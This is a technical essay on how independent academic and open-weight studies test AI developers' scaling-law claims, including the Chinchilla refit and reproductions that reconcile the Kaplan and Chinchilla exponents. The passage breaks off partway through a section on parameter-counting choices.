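# Open-weight and academic scaling studies as independent checks on AI developers' scaling claims

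## What developers claim about scaling and what an independent check requires

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and its predictions improve regularly as developers spend more on training it. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that describe this improvement. Developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use the curve to predict how a much larger model will perform. They often publish little of the evidence for their largest models. Academics, non-profit groups and some rival companies have tested parts of this method on public data and on models that anyone can download. Most of them work far below frontier scale, meaning the compute used in the largest training runs of the day. Readers therefore need to know whether the developers'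 claims hold in the runs that outsiders can inspect, and whether the results of those runs also apply to the runs that outsiders can't inspect.

### Loss, compute and the formula that connects them

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is its average prediction error on text outside its training data. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a lower loss is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and carries the same information. A perplexity of 7 is roughly equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

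The number of parameters, N, counts the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D counts the tokens it processes during training. Together they fix the training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the run takes:

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, derives the six by counting operations. To make a prediction, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four, which brings the total to six.

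DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (N), on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Its training compute was about 6ND, which is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers' split of the budget is usually stated as tokens per parameter, which was 20 for Chinchilla. The 6ND approximation is good enough for most purposes. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in six smaller models in detail in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and their totals came within about 10 percent of 6ND.

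That paper introduced Chinchilla and usually goes by its name. It also popularised the formula that most later work starts from:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data because text is not perfectly predictable. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast each term shrinks as N or D grows. Together, the two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

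Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Later work disputed these values, but they show how the formula behaves. For Chinchilla, the parameter penalty is 0.08 and the data penalty is 0.16, for a loss of about 1.94. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using roughly the same compute. Its parameter penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. The difference of just under 0.06 is nearly a fifth of Gopher's reducible loss, and removing it takes no extra compute.

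The formula gives the compute-optimal split, which is the one with the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget C. With C fixed, one percent more parameters means about one percent fewer tokens. Loss is lowest where the effects of these two changes cancel, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N and D gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale. If they differ a little, the best ratio changes with compute. In one of DeepMind's fits, parameters grew as C^0.46 and tokens as C^0.54, so the best ratio doubles with every ten-thousandfold increase in compute, and small errors in an exponent matter a good deal when extrapolating that far.

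### Four claims and where they come from

**Loss falls predictably with compute.** Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters and on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law, which is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, in each of parameters, data and compute, provided that neither of the other two ran short. When compute was allocated optimally, the exponent was 0.050, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The group saw no sign of the line flattening at its upper end, but knew that it eventually had to, because the law lets loss approach zero and text is never fully predictable. They also noticed that two of their equations contradicted each other at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP), give or take a factor of ten. They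 thought this point, beyond which their predictions must fail, was many orders of magnitude away, but Chinchilla reached two thirds of that compute two years later.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known version of the claim. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to smaller models trained with the same methods, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal company code outside the training set. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and reported that it was highly accurate. The models in the fit used "at most 10,000x less compute than GPT-4". Since the report's abstract refers to models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, this most naturally means that the largest model in the loss fit used about one ten-thousandth. On that reading, the extrapolation factor, the compute of the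 predicted run divided by that of the largest run in the fit, was about 10,000. The published evidence is a single plot, with compute rescaled so that GPT-4 equals 1.

**There is a known best split between parameters and tokens.** Here the developers contradicted each other. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and add less than twice the data. Several large models of the next two years, GPT-3 and Gopher among them, accordingly saw only about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that the two quantities should grow in equal proportion. (The causes of the disagreement lie largely in how the two groups ran and counted their experiments.)

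One of their three methods, the IsoFLOP experiment, has become standard. Researchers fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes, each with that budget, and find the size with the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP and extended the trend to Gopher's budget, about 190 times the largest of these. Their three methods gave estimates of 40 to 70 billion parameters for the best model at Gopher's budget. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts and by 67.6 to 60.0 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

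The comparison with Gopher was a real test because the result could have gone the other way, but it was imprecise. DeepMind changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the tokenizer and the data mixture between the two models, and its own smaller trials showed that the new training setup helped by itself. The win over Gopher shows that Gopher was too large for its data. It does not show whether 20 tokens per parameter is better than 60, which is roughly what a 40-billion-parameter model would have received for the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and nothing in between, and that a slight curvature in their results might mean that even their recommended models were too big.

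**Benchmark scores can be forecast.** Developers care more about whether a model will write working code than about its loss. For GPT-4, OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short Python functions, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how smaller models had done on them, and modelled the average logarithm of the pass rate as a power law in compute. The published plot covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored lower than forecast.

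The original claim is narrower than is often assumed. The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, so it cannot predict abilities they lack altogether. OpenAI cautioned that some capabilities "remain hard to predict" and gave the example of a reasoning task on which scores had fallen with scale until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI also registered its forecasts internally before training ended but published them only with the results. Outsiders can rely on a registered forecast only if the developer publishes it before the training run ends.

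**A method that does better in small runs will also do better in large ones.** This claim is older than the others, and daily research relies on it most, since nobody can afford to compare two designs at full size. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on growing amounts of data. Error fell as a power law in each field, and better designs lowered the whole curve without changing its exponent. If that is right, a design that makes 10 percent fewer errors on a small dataset will make 10 percent fewer on a dataset a thousand times larger, and researchers can use small runs to choose between designs.

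Tests on a small dataset reliably show which design will do better on a large one only if both designs improve with the same exponent. Suppose one design starts with 10 percent less error but improves with an exponent of 0.07, while its rival improves with an exponent of 0.10. After a thousandfold increase in data, the rival has roughly 10 percent less error. Hestness and colleagues also warned that the small dataset must be large enough for error to follow the power law, and left open how to tell when it is.

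*Tensor Programs V* (2022), a paper led by Microsoft researchers, claims that hyperparameters tuned on a small model can be reused on a much larger one. Hyperparameters are the training settings that a developer chooses, such as learning rate and batch size. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate shifts as the network gets wider, by about a factor of ten in one of the paper's examples. The paper gives rules for rescaling each layer's initial values and learning rate so that the best settings stay the same as the network widens. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters, copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the full training run. The claim does not cover settings that guard against overfitting, such as dropout, which do not transfer.

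The general version of the claim remains in dispute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write that scaling laws "have yet to fully deliver" the cheap experiments expected of them, and attribute this mainly to too little tuning of small models. They recovered an accurate scaling law when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each model size, but could not recover a usable one when they tried only 4 or 16.

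Forecasters and regulators also rely on these claims. A forecaster who projects AI progress from expected spending on chips assumes that more compute lowers loss, and that lower loss improves abilities, at a steady rate. A regulator who sets a legal threshold in FLOP assumes that training compute is a fair proxy for a model's abilities. Gopher and Chinchilla would fall on the same side of nearly any such threshold, yet they differ by more than seven points on MMLU. Forecasters and regulators cannot judge how far to trust these assumptions if the only evidence comes from the firms whose products they are assessing.

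### What outsiders can see

How much anyone can check depends on what the developer releases. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that users reach only through an interface, with a hidden procedure between their input and the output. GPT-4 is a clear example, since OpenAI withheld its size, architecture, training compute and data. An outsider can score such a model on a benchmark but cannot place it on a scaling curve without knowing its size, training compute or amount of data.

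For an open-weight model, the developer releases the trained parameters and enough code to run them. Researchers can then measure the model's loss on any text, since they can see the full set of probabilities it assigns. They usually know N, and can estimate C if they accept the developer's figure for D. Models with different tokenizers split text into different units of prediction, so researchers often convert losses to loss per byte of text before comparing them. They cannot establish which texts the model trained on, or whether the benchmark questions were among them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most models described as "open source" are actually open-weight, because their developers keep back the training code and data.

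A fully open model is released with its weights, data and code, and ideally with the logs and intermediate versions from training. *Instella* (2025), which presents one such family of 3-billion-parameter models, says that withholding data hinders the study of scaling laws, among other things. It also acknowledges that earlier fully open models of that size scored considerably lower than the best open-weight ones on hard benchmarks. The models that outsiders can examine most thoroughly have therefore tended not to be the strongest ones.

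A scaling law depends on dozens of small training runs, which often stay private even when the model is open and the paper is detailed. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 stated a numerical law, 28 described how they had fitted the curve, 19 supplied analysis code and 17 supplied the underlying scores or model checkpoints. Readers therefore cannot check the curve in most of these papers, whoever wrote them.

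### What makes a check independent

A study can be independent of a developer in some respects, such as its people, data, code, funding or incentives, and not in others. Hoffmann and colleagues had a different employer, training text and models from Kaplan and colleagues, and their correction of the earlier work changed how the industry trains models. But both groups worked for companies that build large models, and neither result was easy for outsiders to inspect. Lourie and colleagues include researchers from Meta and New York University, so their study is not purely academic, but it does not test Meta's own claims and should not be dismissed.

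Incentives are the hardest of these to assess. A company raising money for a larger computing cluster benefits if investors believe that larger models will improve as predicted. An academic gains more from overturning a famous result than from confirming it. Neither motive makes a finding wrong, but agreement between people with opposed interests is stronger evidence than agreement between people who share the same interests.

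Shared data is probably a more common problem. DeepMind did not release the losses behind the Chinchilla fit, so Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), recovered part of the data from the original paper. Li and colleagues used the same 245 recovered points in their analysis and acknowledged that the recovery may have introduced errors. Any such errors would affect both studies. Two papers that reach the same conclusion from the same dataset are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

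A shared fitting method can have the same effect. Fitting the loss formula means searching for the best values of five constants, and the result can depend on where the search starts. When Li and colleagues started from the values that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, they got nearly the same values back, although a search from thousands of other starting points found a closer fit to the data. The result also depends on which runs are included. When they discarded every run with more than 18 tokens per parameter, the best ratio at large budgets came out below 18, and when they kept only runs with 22 or more, it came out above 22. A second team that copies the first team's grid of experiments could therefore reproduce its answer for reasons that have little to do with language models. Most outside studies are also limited in model size. Only 13 of the 51 papers in the survey reported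 training a model above 2 billion parameters, so most of the studies would miss a trend that changes beyond that point.

People use the word "replication" for several activities that expose different mistakes. Reproducing a calculation means fitting the curve again to the original measurements, as Besiroglu and colleagues did. This takes little compute and exposes errors in the arithmetic or statistics, but if the original models were badly trained, the new fit will be as misleading as the old one. Repeating an experiment means training new models by the original recipe. This can reveal faults in the training or gaps in the published description, but it takes substantial compute, so academics have mostly done it with models below a billion parameters.

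Testing a claim under new conditions means changing something, such as the text, the architecture or the scale. Hoffmann and colleagues did a little of this themselves by repeating their IsoFLOP analysis on public web text and on computer code. They found that the best model size grew as C^0.50 and C^0.53, close to the original exponent of 0.49. Only this kind of test can show that a law is general, but a failure is harder to interpret, because a law that fails on new data may still hold for the original data. Scale is the condition that matters most for the developers' claims, and it is also the one outsiders can least afford to change.

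## Re-analysing the data behind the Chinchilla paper

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and three co-authors at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, refitted the Chinchilla formula to losses they had read off one of the original paper's charts.

The re-analysis examined the third of three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used to estimate the best model size, because its result disagreed with the other two. In the first method, they trained models of fixed sizes on varying numbers of tokens and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The second was the IsoFLOP experiments, and the third fitted the loss formula to all these runs. The first two methods put the best model for Gopher's budget at roughly 60 to 70 billion parameters, and the third put it at 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed the gap and offered a plausible explanation that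 turned out to be wrong. They argued that their fitting procedure gave little weight to runs that the formula described badly, many of which were small, so the large runs dominated. Since the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute, the formula would then favour smaller models.

### Recovering the runs from a chart

The chart is a scatter plot with one circle for each training run. A circle's horizontal position gives the training compute, its vertical position the model size, and its colour the loss. The number of tokens D follows from the compute C and model size N through C ≈ 6ND. The paper's PDF stores each circle as a drawing instruction with exact coordinates. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the file to a text-based graphics format, read off the position and colour of every circle, and used the chart's colour bar to convert colours to losses. This gave them data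 for 245 of DeepMind's more than 400 runs.

The recovered data are a little rough. The colour bar has only 256 shades, so each loss is accurate to about 0.01. The vertical axis has no tick marks, so the group estimated the scale from the position of the text labels. Five runs, all trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, had losses up to 70 percent higher than others with similar compute, and nobody outside DeepMind knows why. The group left them out of its main fit, which used the remaining 240 runs.

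They followed DeepMind's published fitting procedure and got a different formula:

L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The largest changes are in the data term, whose exponent rises from 0.28 to 0.37, and in the irreducible loss, which rises from 1.69 to 1.82. The new formula fits 90 percent of the recovered losses more closely than the published one does.

### Rounded numbers and an early stop

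One cause was rounding. The paper gives the data exponent β as 0.28, but comments left in the manuscript's source file give 0.2849. This small difference matters when D is large. At D = 10^11, dividing by D^0.28 instead of D^0.2849 makes the data term about 13 percent too large, since (10^11)^0.0049 is about 1.13. Anyone who copied the formula from the paper therefore overestimated the loss from limited data.

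The other cause was that the optimiser, the algorithm that searches for the five constants, stopped before it reached the best values. An optimiser keeps adjusting the constants until further steps bring too little improvement. DeepMind's team had set it to minimise the average error over the runs instead of the sum, and averaging over hundreds of runs made every improvement hundreds of times smaller. Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this publicly after the first version of the replication appeared. The explanation also fits Li and colleagues' finding that the constants hardly changed when they started their own search from the published values.

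The early stop also explains why the paper's confidence interval for the third method is implausibly narrow. Under that method, the best model size grows with compute as C^a, where a = β/(α+β). DeepMind gave an 80 percent interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, which doesn't even include its own printed estimate of 0.46. Its interval for the IsoFLOP method ran from 0.462 to 0.534. Besiroglu and colleagues used 240 runs and estimated an interval for the third method about 0.05 wide, some 50 times wider than DeepMind's. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval 50 times narrower would need 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, and DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500.

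DeepMind's team had calculated its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on many random samples of the data and measuring how much the answer varies. When every repetition stops almost where it started, the answers barely vary, so the estimate looks very precise. The narrow interval should have been a warning that the search wasn't working.

### The best model for Gopher's budget

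The effect on the recommendation is easy to compute. Minimising the formula for a fixed budget C gives the best number of parameters:

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

At C = 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the budget of both Gopher and Chinchilla, C/6 is 9.67 × 10^22. With the constants printed in the paper, G is 1.34 and the exponent is 0.4516, so (C/6)^0.4516 is 2.40 × 10^10 and N is 32 billion parameters. Dividing C/6 by N gives 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 per parameter. With the refitted constants, G is 0.1196 and the exponent is 0.5126, so (C/6)^0.5126 is 6.06 × 10^11 and N is 72 billion.

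| Constants | α | β | A | B | Best model size | Best number of tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Unrounded, from the source file | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refitted | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The refit therefore overturned the published formula but supported the paper's main recommendation, which that formula had contradicted. It also made DeepMind's explanation of why the third method disagreed with the others unnecessary.

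The unrounded constants reproduce the 40 billion that DeepMind reported, so the rounding happened after the analysis. Rounding accounts for most of the poor fit. On the log-likelihood scale, where higher is better, the printed constants score 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refitted ones 880. Yet correcting the rounding moves the recommended model size by only 8 billion parameters, while correcting the early stop moves it by another 32 billion. Two formulas can fit the same runs almost equally well and still imply very different model sizes for a run 200 times larger.

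Choosing the wrong split raises the loss less than the table might suggest. According to the refitted formula, the 32-billion-parameter model would end with a loss only 0.007 higher than the 72-billion one. That is equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the compute, which is a lot of money in a large run. But the difference is too small to read from the colour of a single circle, and only shows in the pattern across hundreds of runs. The refit also shrinks the predicted advantage of Chinchilla over Gopher from nearly 0.06 to 0.026, so the original formula overestimated both the gain from rebalancing and the amount of rebalancing needed.

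The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also imprecise. At a training budget of 10^26 FLOP, the refit is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40, so the best model could have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

The error mattered mostly to people who used the formula for something other than the ratio. The formula predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data, which the first two methods cannot do, so researchers had used it widely. In its summary of *Chinchilla Scaling*, Epoch AI lists work on the cost of serving models to users, on the carbon emissions of training, and on whether developers would run out of text, along with several of its own studies. It concludes that many of these results may need revision.

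### Possible errors in the recovered data

In April 2024, a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, also titled *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked Epoch AI's replication by extracting the circles directly from the original PDF. Its compute figures agreed with Epoch AI's to five decimal places, but its model sizes differed by about 10 percent. The author attributed the difference to the missing tick marks. Epoch AI had estimated the height of the text labels to place the axis, and the resulting scale was inconsistent with the chart's dashed line labelled 40 billion.

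Besiroglu replied that the line probably stood for 39.5 or 39.6 billion, which the label had rounded. The author then checked a neighbouring plot, which indicated 39.554 billion. On a logarithmic axis, this tiny shift is enough to produce the 10 percent difference. It also makes the line match the spacing that Epoch AI had used, so there was probably no error, although the post still describes one.

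Using the altered sizes would have made little difference. When the author refitted the formula with them, the irreducible loss and both exponents stayed the same to two decimal places, and the coefficient A rose from 514 to 548.5. With the exponents held fixed, that increase raises the best model size by about 10 percent, while the printed formula and the refit differ by more than a factor of two.

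The model sizes DeepMind reported are also in doubt. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the parameters of 50 models from the layer counts and widths listed in the Chinchilla paper. Their totals differed from the reported ones for every model, by 7.4 percent on average and by as much as 15.2 percent. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four matches 44 of the 50 reported sizes, but the Chinchilla paper does not say why there would be a fifth. When they reran Epoch AI's code with each set of sizes, the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

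They then deliberately distorted the model sizes to see what would change the answer. Multiplying every size by the same factor changes the best ratio but leaves it nearly constant as compute grows. Adding the same number of parameters to every model has a larger effect because it changes the slope of the curve. When they added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Forty million parameters is negligible in a model with 16 billion, but the smallest model in the set has only 42 million. A choice about how to count parameters that matters only for the smallest models can therefore change the forecast for the largest.

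The formula itself is also open to question because it assumes that the penalties for too few parameters and too little data add up. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that two flexible methods, kernel regression and a small neural network, predicted held-out losses on the same recovered runs better than the formula did. *Skaling* (2026) tried a more general law in which the two penalties can interact, but on the Chinchilla measurements this law stayed close to the simple sum and was about as accurate. The formula seems adequate for these data, though not the best description of them. Agreement with the IsoFLOP method is weaker support than it seems, partly because both methods use many of the same runs and partly because *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the IsoFLOP curve fits.

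### Predicting the larger runs from the smaller ones

A formula that fits existing runs well may still fail to predict larger ones. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) used the recovered data to test prediction, which is closer to what developers claim. They fitted curves to the 221 runs with models of up to 4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of the 24 runs with larger models.

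They compared three estimators. The first was a power law of the same general kind as DeepMind's, fitted to all 221 runs. The second was the same power law fitted without the runs whose loss was above 3.15, which they thought had probably been cut short or badly trained. The third was a quadratic surface in the logarithms of N and D. One of the 24 larger runs also had a loss above 3.15, so they reported the errors with and without it.

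| Estimator | Runs in the fit | Exponent for best model size | Average error, 23 larger runs | Average error, all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, all small runs | 221 | 0.67 | 1.92% | 1.96% |
| Power law, high-loss runs dropped | 205 | 0.56 | 1.34% | 2.34% |
| Quadratic surface, high-loss runs dropped | 205 | 0.53 | 0.79% | 1.86% |

Errors of 1 or 2 percent matter because most of a model's loss is irreducible and easy to predict. At a loss of 2, an error of 1.34 percent is 0.027, about equal to the difference that the refitted formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. The test was also fairly easy, since the largest held-out models have only about four times as many parameters as the largest used in the fit.

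The exponents are more worrying than the errors. Sixteen poor runs out of 221 were enough to move the estimate from 0.56 to 0.67, most of the way to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had published. When Zhao and Ren fitted runs of every size, again without the high-loss ones, they got 0.48. Their 90 percent intervals for the first two estimates are narrow and do not overlap, because they account for noise from reading the chart but not for the choice of which runs to keep. That choice is hard to defend from the data alone, because the chart does not record learning rates and nobody can check whether the dropped runs were badly trained. Zhao and Ren call the cut-off an empirical filter.

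The quadratic surface has the lowest errors, but it isn't clearly the best guide for choosing a training run. When Zhao and Ren used each fit to pick the run with the lowest predicted loss at high compute, the surface's picks had a loss 0.007 higher on average than the best run available, compared with 0.014 for the trimmed power law. When they instead picked the run nearest to each fit's line of best model sizes, the gap was 0.071 for the surface and 0.039 for the trimmed power law. Far enough beyond the data, a quadratic must also either turn upwards or fall without limit instead of levelling off, so it can't replace the formula for long extrapolations.

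Their separate test on Pythia, a suite of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, gave larger errors. They fitted curves of loss against model size to the five smallest models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of three larger ones, up to 12 billion, on a task of guessing the last word of a passage. A power law without an irreducible loss had an average error of 22 percent, and adding that constant cut the error to 5.89 percent. For a second version of the suite, trained on the same text with duplicates removed, the error was 10.22 percent. A five-constant curve fitted the small models best but predicted the large ones worst, with errors of 33 and 23 percent. Five model sizes are too few to estimate five constants reliably, so the curve fitted noise in the data.

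### The runs that are not on the chart

This work can establish whether DeepMind's conclusion follows from DeepMind's data, and it shows that the main recommendation does follow. The refit exposed mistakes and could easily have contradicted the paper, so its support for the recommendation deserves some weight.

Re-analysis cannot establish whether the recovered runs are typical. At least 155 runs are missing from the set, and outsiders don't know whether they resemble the 245 that were recovered. The recovered runs all used one company's training code and one private collection of text. If DeepMind had chosen poor learning rates for its small models, every fit to these 245 points would be affected, however careful the analyst was, and finding the error would take new training runs.

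## Repeating the experiments with academic budgets

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put it at roughly C^0.50. Given 100 times the compute, a developer who followed Kaplan would make the model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as many tokens, while one who followed Hoffmann would multiply both by 10. After a 10,000-fold increase in compute, Kaplan's recommended model would be about eight times the size of Hoffmann's.

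Refitting the Chinchilla data can't explain this gap, because Kaplan's runs differed from DeepMind's in many ways. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it over a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for runs of every length. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule of the wrong length raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens. Testing that required training new models and changing one thing at a time.

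### From Kaplan's exponent to Chinchilla's

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the scaling experiments in over 900 training runs. The group, mostly from Tel Aviv University and the University of Washington, used 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two public datasets. OpenWebText2 resembles Kaplan's training text, and RefinedWeb resembles about half of Chinchilla's. They ran a version of DeepMind's IsoFLOP experiment at 12 compute budgets, the largest about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. One of these experiments with a fixed schedule used about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP in total, roughly a four-thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute.

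They began by copying Kaplan's schedule, batch size (the amount of text processed between updates to the model) and way of counting parameters. This gave exponents of 0.86 and 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured directly. Kaplan's better-known 0.73 came from a later correction for batch size.

The first correction concerned the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team had left it out when counting parameters and compute. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but it excluded about 90 percent of the total in the experiment's smallest models. Counting the layer lowered the exponent to 0.70 on OpenWebText2 and 0.71 on RefinedWeb.

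The next factor was warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At small budgets, the best run would have ended before the warmup did, so small models needed extra tokens to get past it. This made the best number of tokens look too high at low compute, so it seemed to grow too slowly as compute increased, and the best model size seemed to grow too fast. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter, and the exponent fell to 0.60.

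They then tested DeepMind's explanation by giving each run a learning-rate schedule that matched its length, but the exponent only fell to 0.57. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one optimiser setting to each model's size closed the gap. With Kaplan's fixed batch size, the smallest models had trained for only a few hundred steps. The tuned runs gave exponents of 0.52 and 0.50 with a learning rate that never decayed after warmup, so decay isn't needed to get Chinchilla's exponent.

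| Version of the experiment | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Growth in best model size for 100 times the compute (RefinedWeb) | Best tokens per parameter across budgets (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 | 47 times | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 26 times | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 16 times | 7 to 50 |
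| Decay matched to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 | 14 times | 10 to 39 |
| Settings tuned by model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 10 times | 14 to 16 |

As a further check, Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored Kaplan's long warmup and his way of counting. This gave 0.72, close to the adjusted 0.73, so they could reproduce both of Kaplan's figures as well as Chinchilla's.

The group tuned its settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's own ratio, so the tuning might have favoured Chinchilla's answer. They think this unlikely because the original settings had mainly handicapped short runs, so further tuning of the longer ones would have gained little. They also tuned only on RefinedWeb and got nearly the same exponent on the other dataset, which makes such a bias less likely. In their survey of scaling studies, Li and colleagues raise the separate concern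 that each fit rests on only 16 training runs, with losses interpolated between saved versions of the models.

The fitted law also predicts an optimal model size for Chinchilla's compute budget that is within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size, although that budget is more than 20,000 times the largest used in the fit. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepMind chose Chinchilla's size from its own fitted curves and never measured the optimum at that scale.

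### Parameter counting on its own

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team had also excluded the input embeddings, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers. The size of these vocabulary layers grows in proportion to the model's width. The rest of the network grows with the square of the width times the number of layers, or roughly the cube of the width if the model keeps its shape. Pearce and Song therefore related the total number of parameters to the number N outside the vocabulary layers by

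N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

and took the constant from the models in the Chinchilla paper. When N is 1 million, the total is 5.7 million. When N is 1 billion, the total is only 1.05 billion. A thousandfold increase by Kaplan's count is therefore a 182-fold increase in the whole model.

Pearce and Song put this relation into the Chinchilla loss formula and worked out what Kaplan's team would have seen. The best model size, measured Kaplan's way, doesn't follow a power law. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the slope is about 0.76 for very small models, rises a little around 10 million parameters and then falls towards 0.51. Kaplan's models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so much of his data came from the steep part. When they simulated 20 models over that range and fitted a single power law, they got an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's.

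The calculation assumes the Chinchilla formula, so it can't confirm that formula. It shows that if Chinchilla's exponent is right, one would expect to measure about the exponent Kaplan found. The new evidence comes from five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, that the two researchers trained as a check. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary layers. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference, with exponents between 0.46 and 0.49 when they tuned the learning rate. Using a single untuned rate for all five models gave 0.58.

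The two studies agree that counting was the largest cause, but they disagree about how much else is needed. Pearce and Song get to 0.73 or above from counting alone, while Porian and colleagues needed both the counting and the long warmup to reach 0.72. Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song missed the warmup problem and used about a thousandth as much compute. I would not rely on the exact shares, since each correction's effect depends on which models are in the experiment and which other errors remain when it is made. Data quality may also have contributed somewhat, as DeepSeek's researchers have suggested.

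### Other choices that move the exponent

According to Li and colleagues, 15 of the 51 papers they surveyed don't explain how they counted parameters or compute, the choice that contributed most to the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results. Most of the papers that state how many data points they fitted used fewer than 50. Li and colleagues also trained their own models, from 12 million to 1 billion parameters, to see how much such choices matter.

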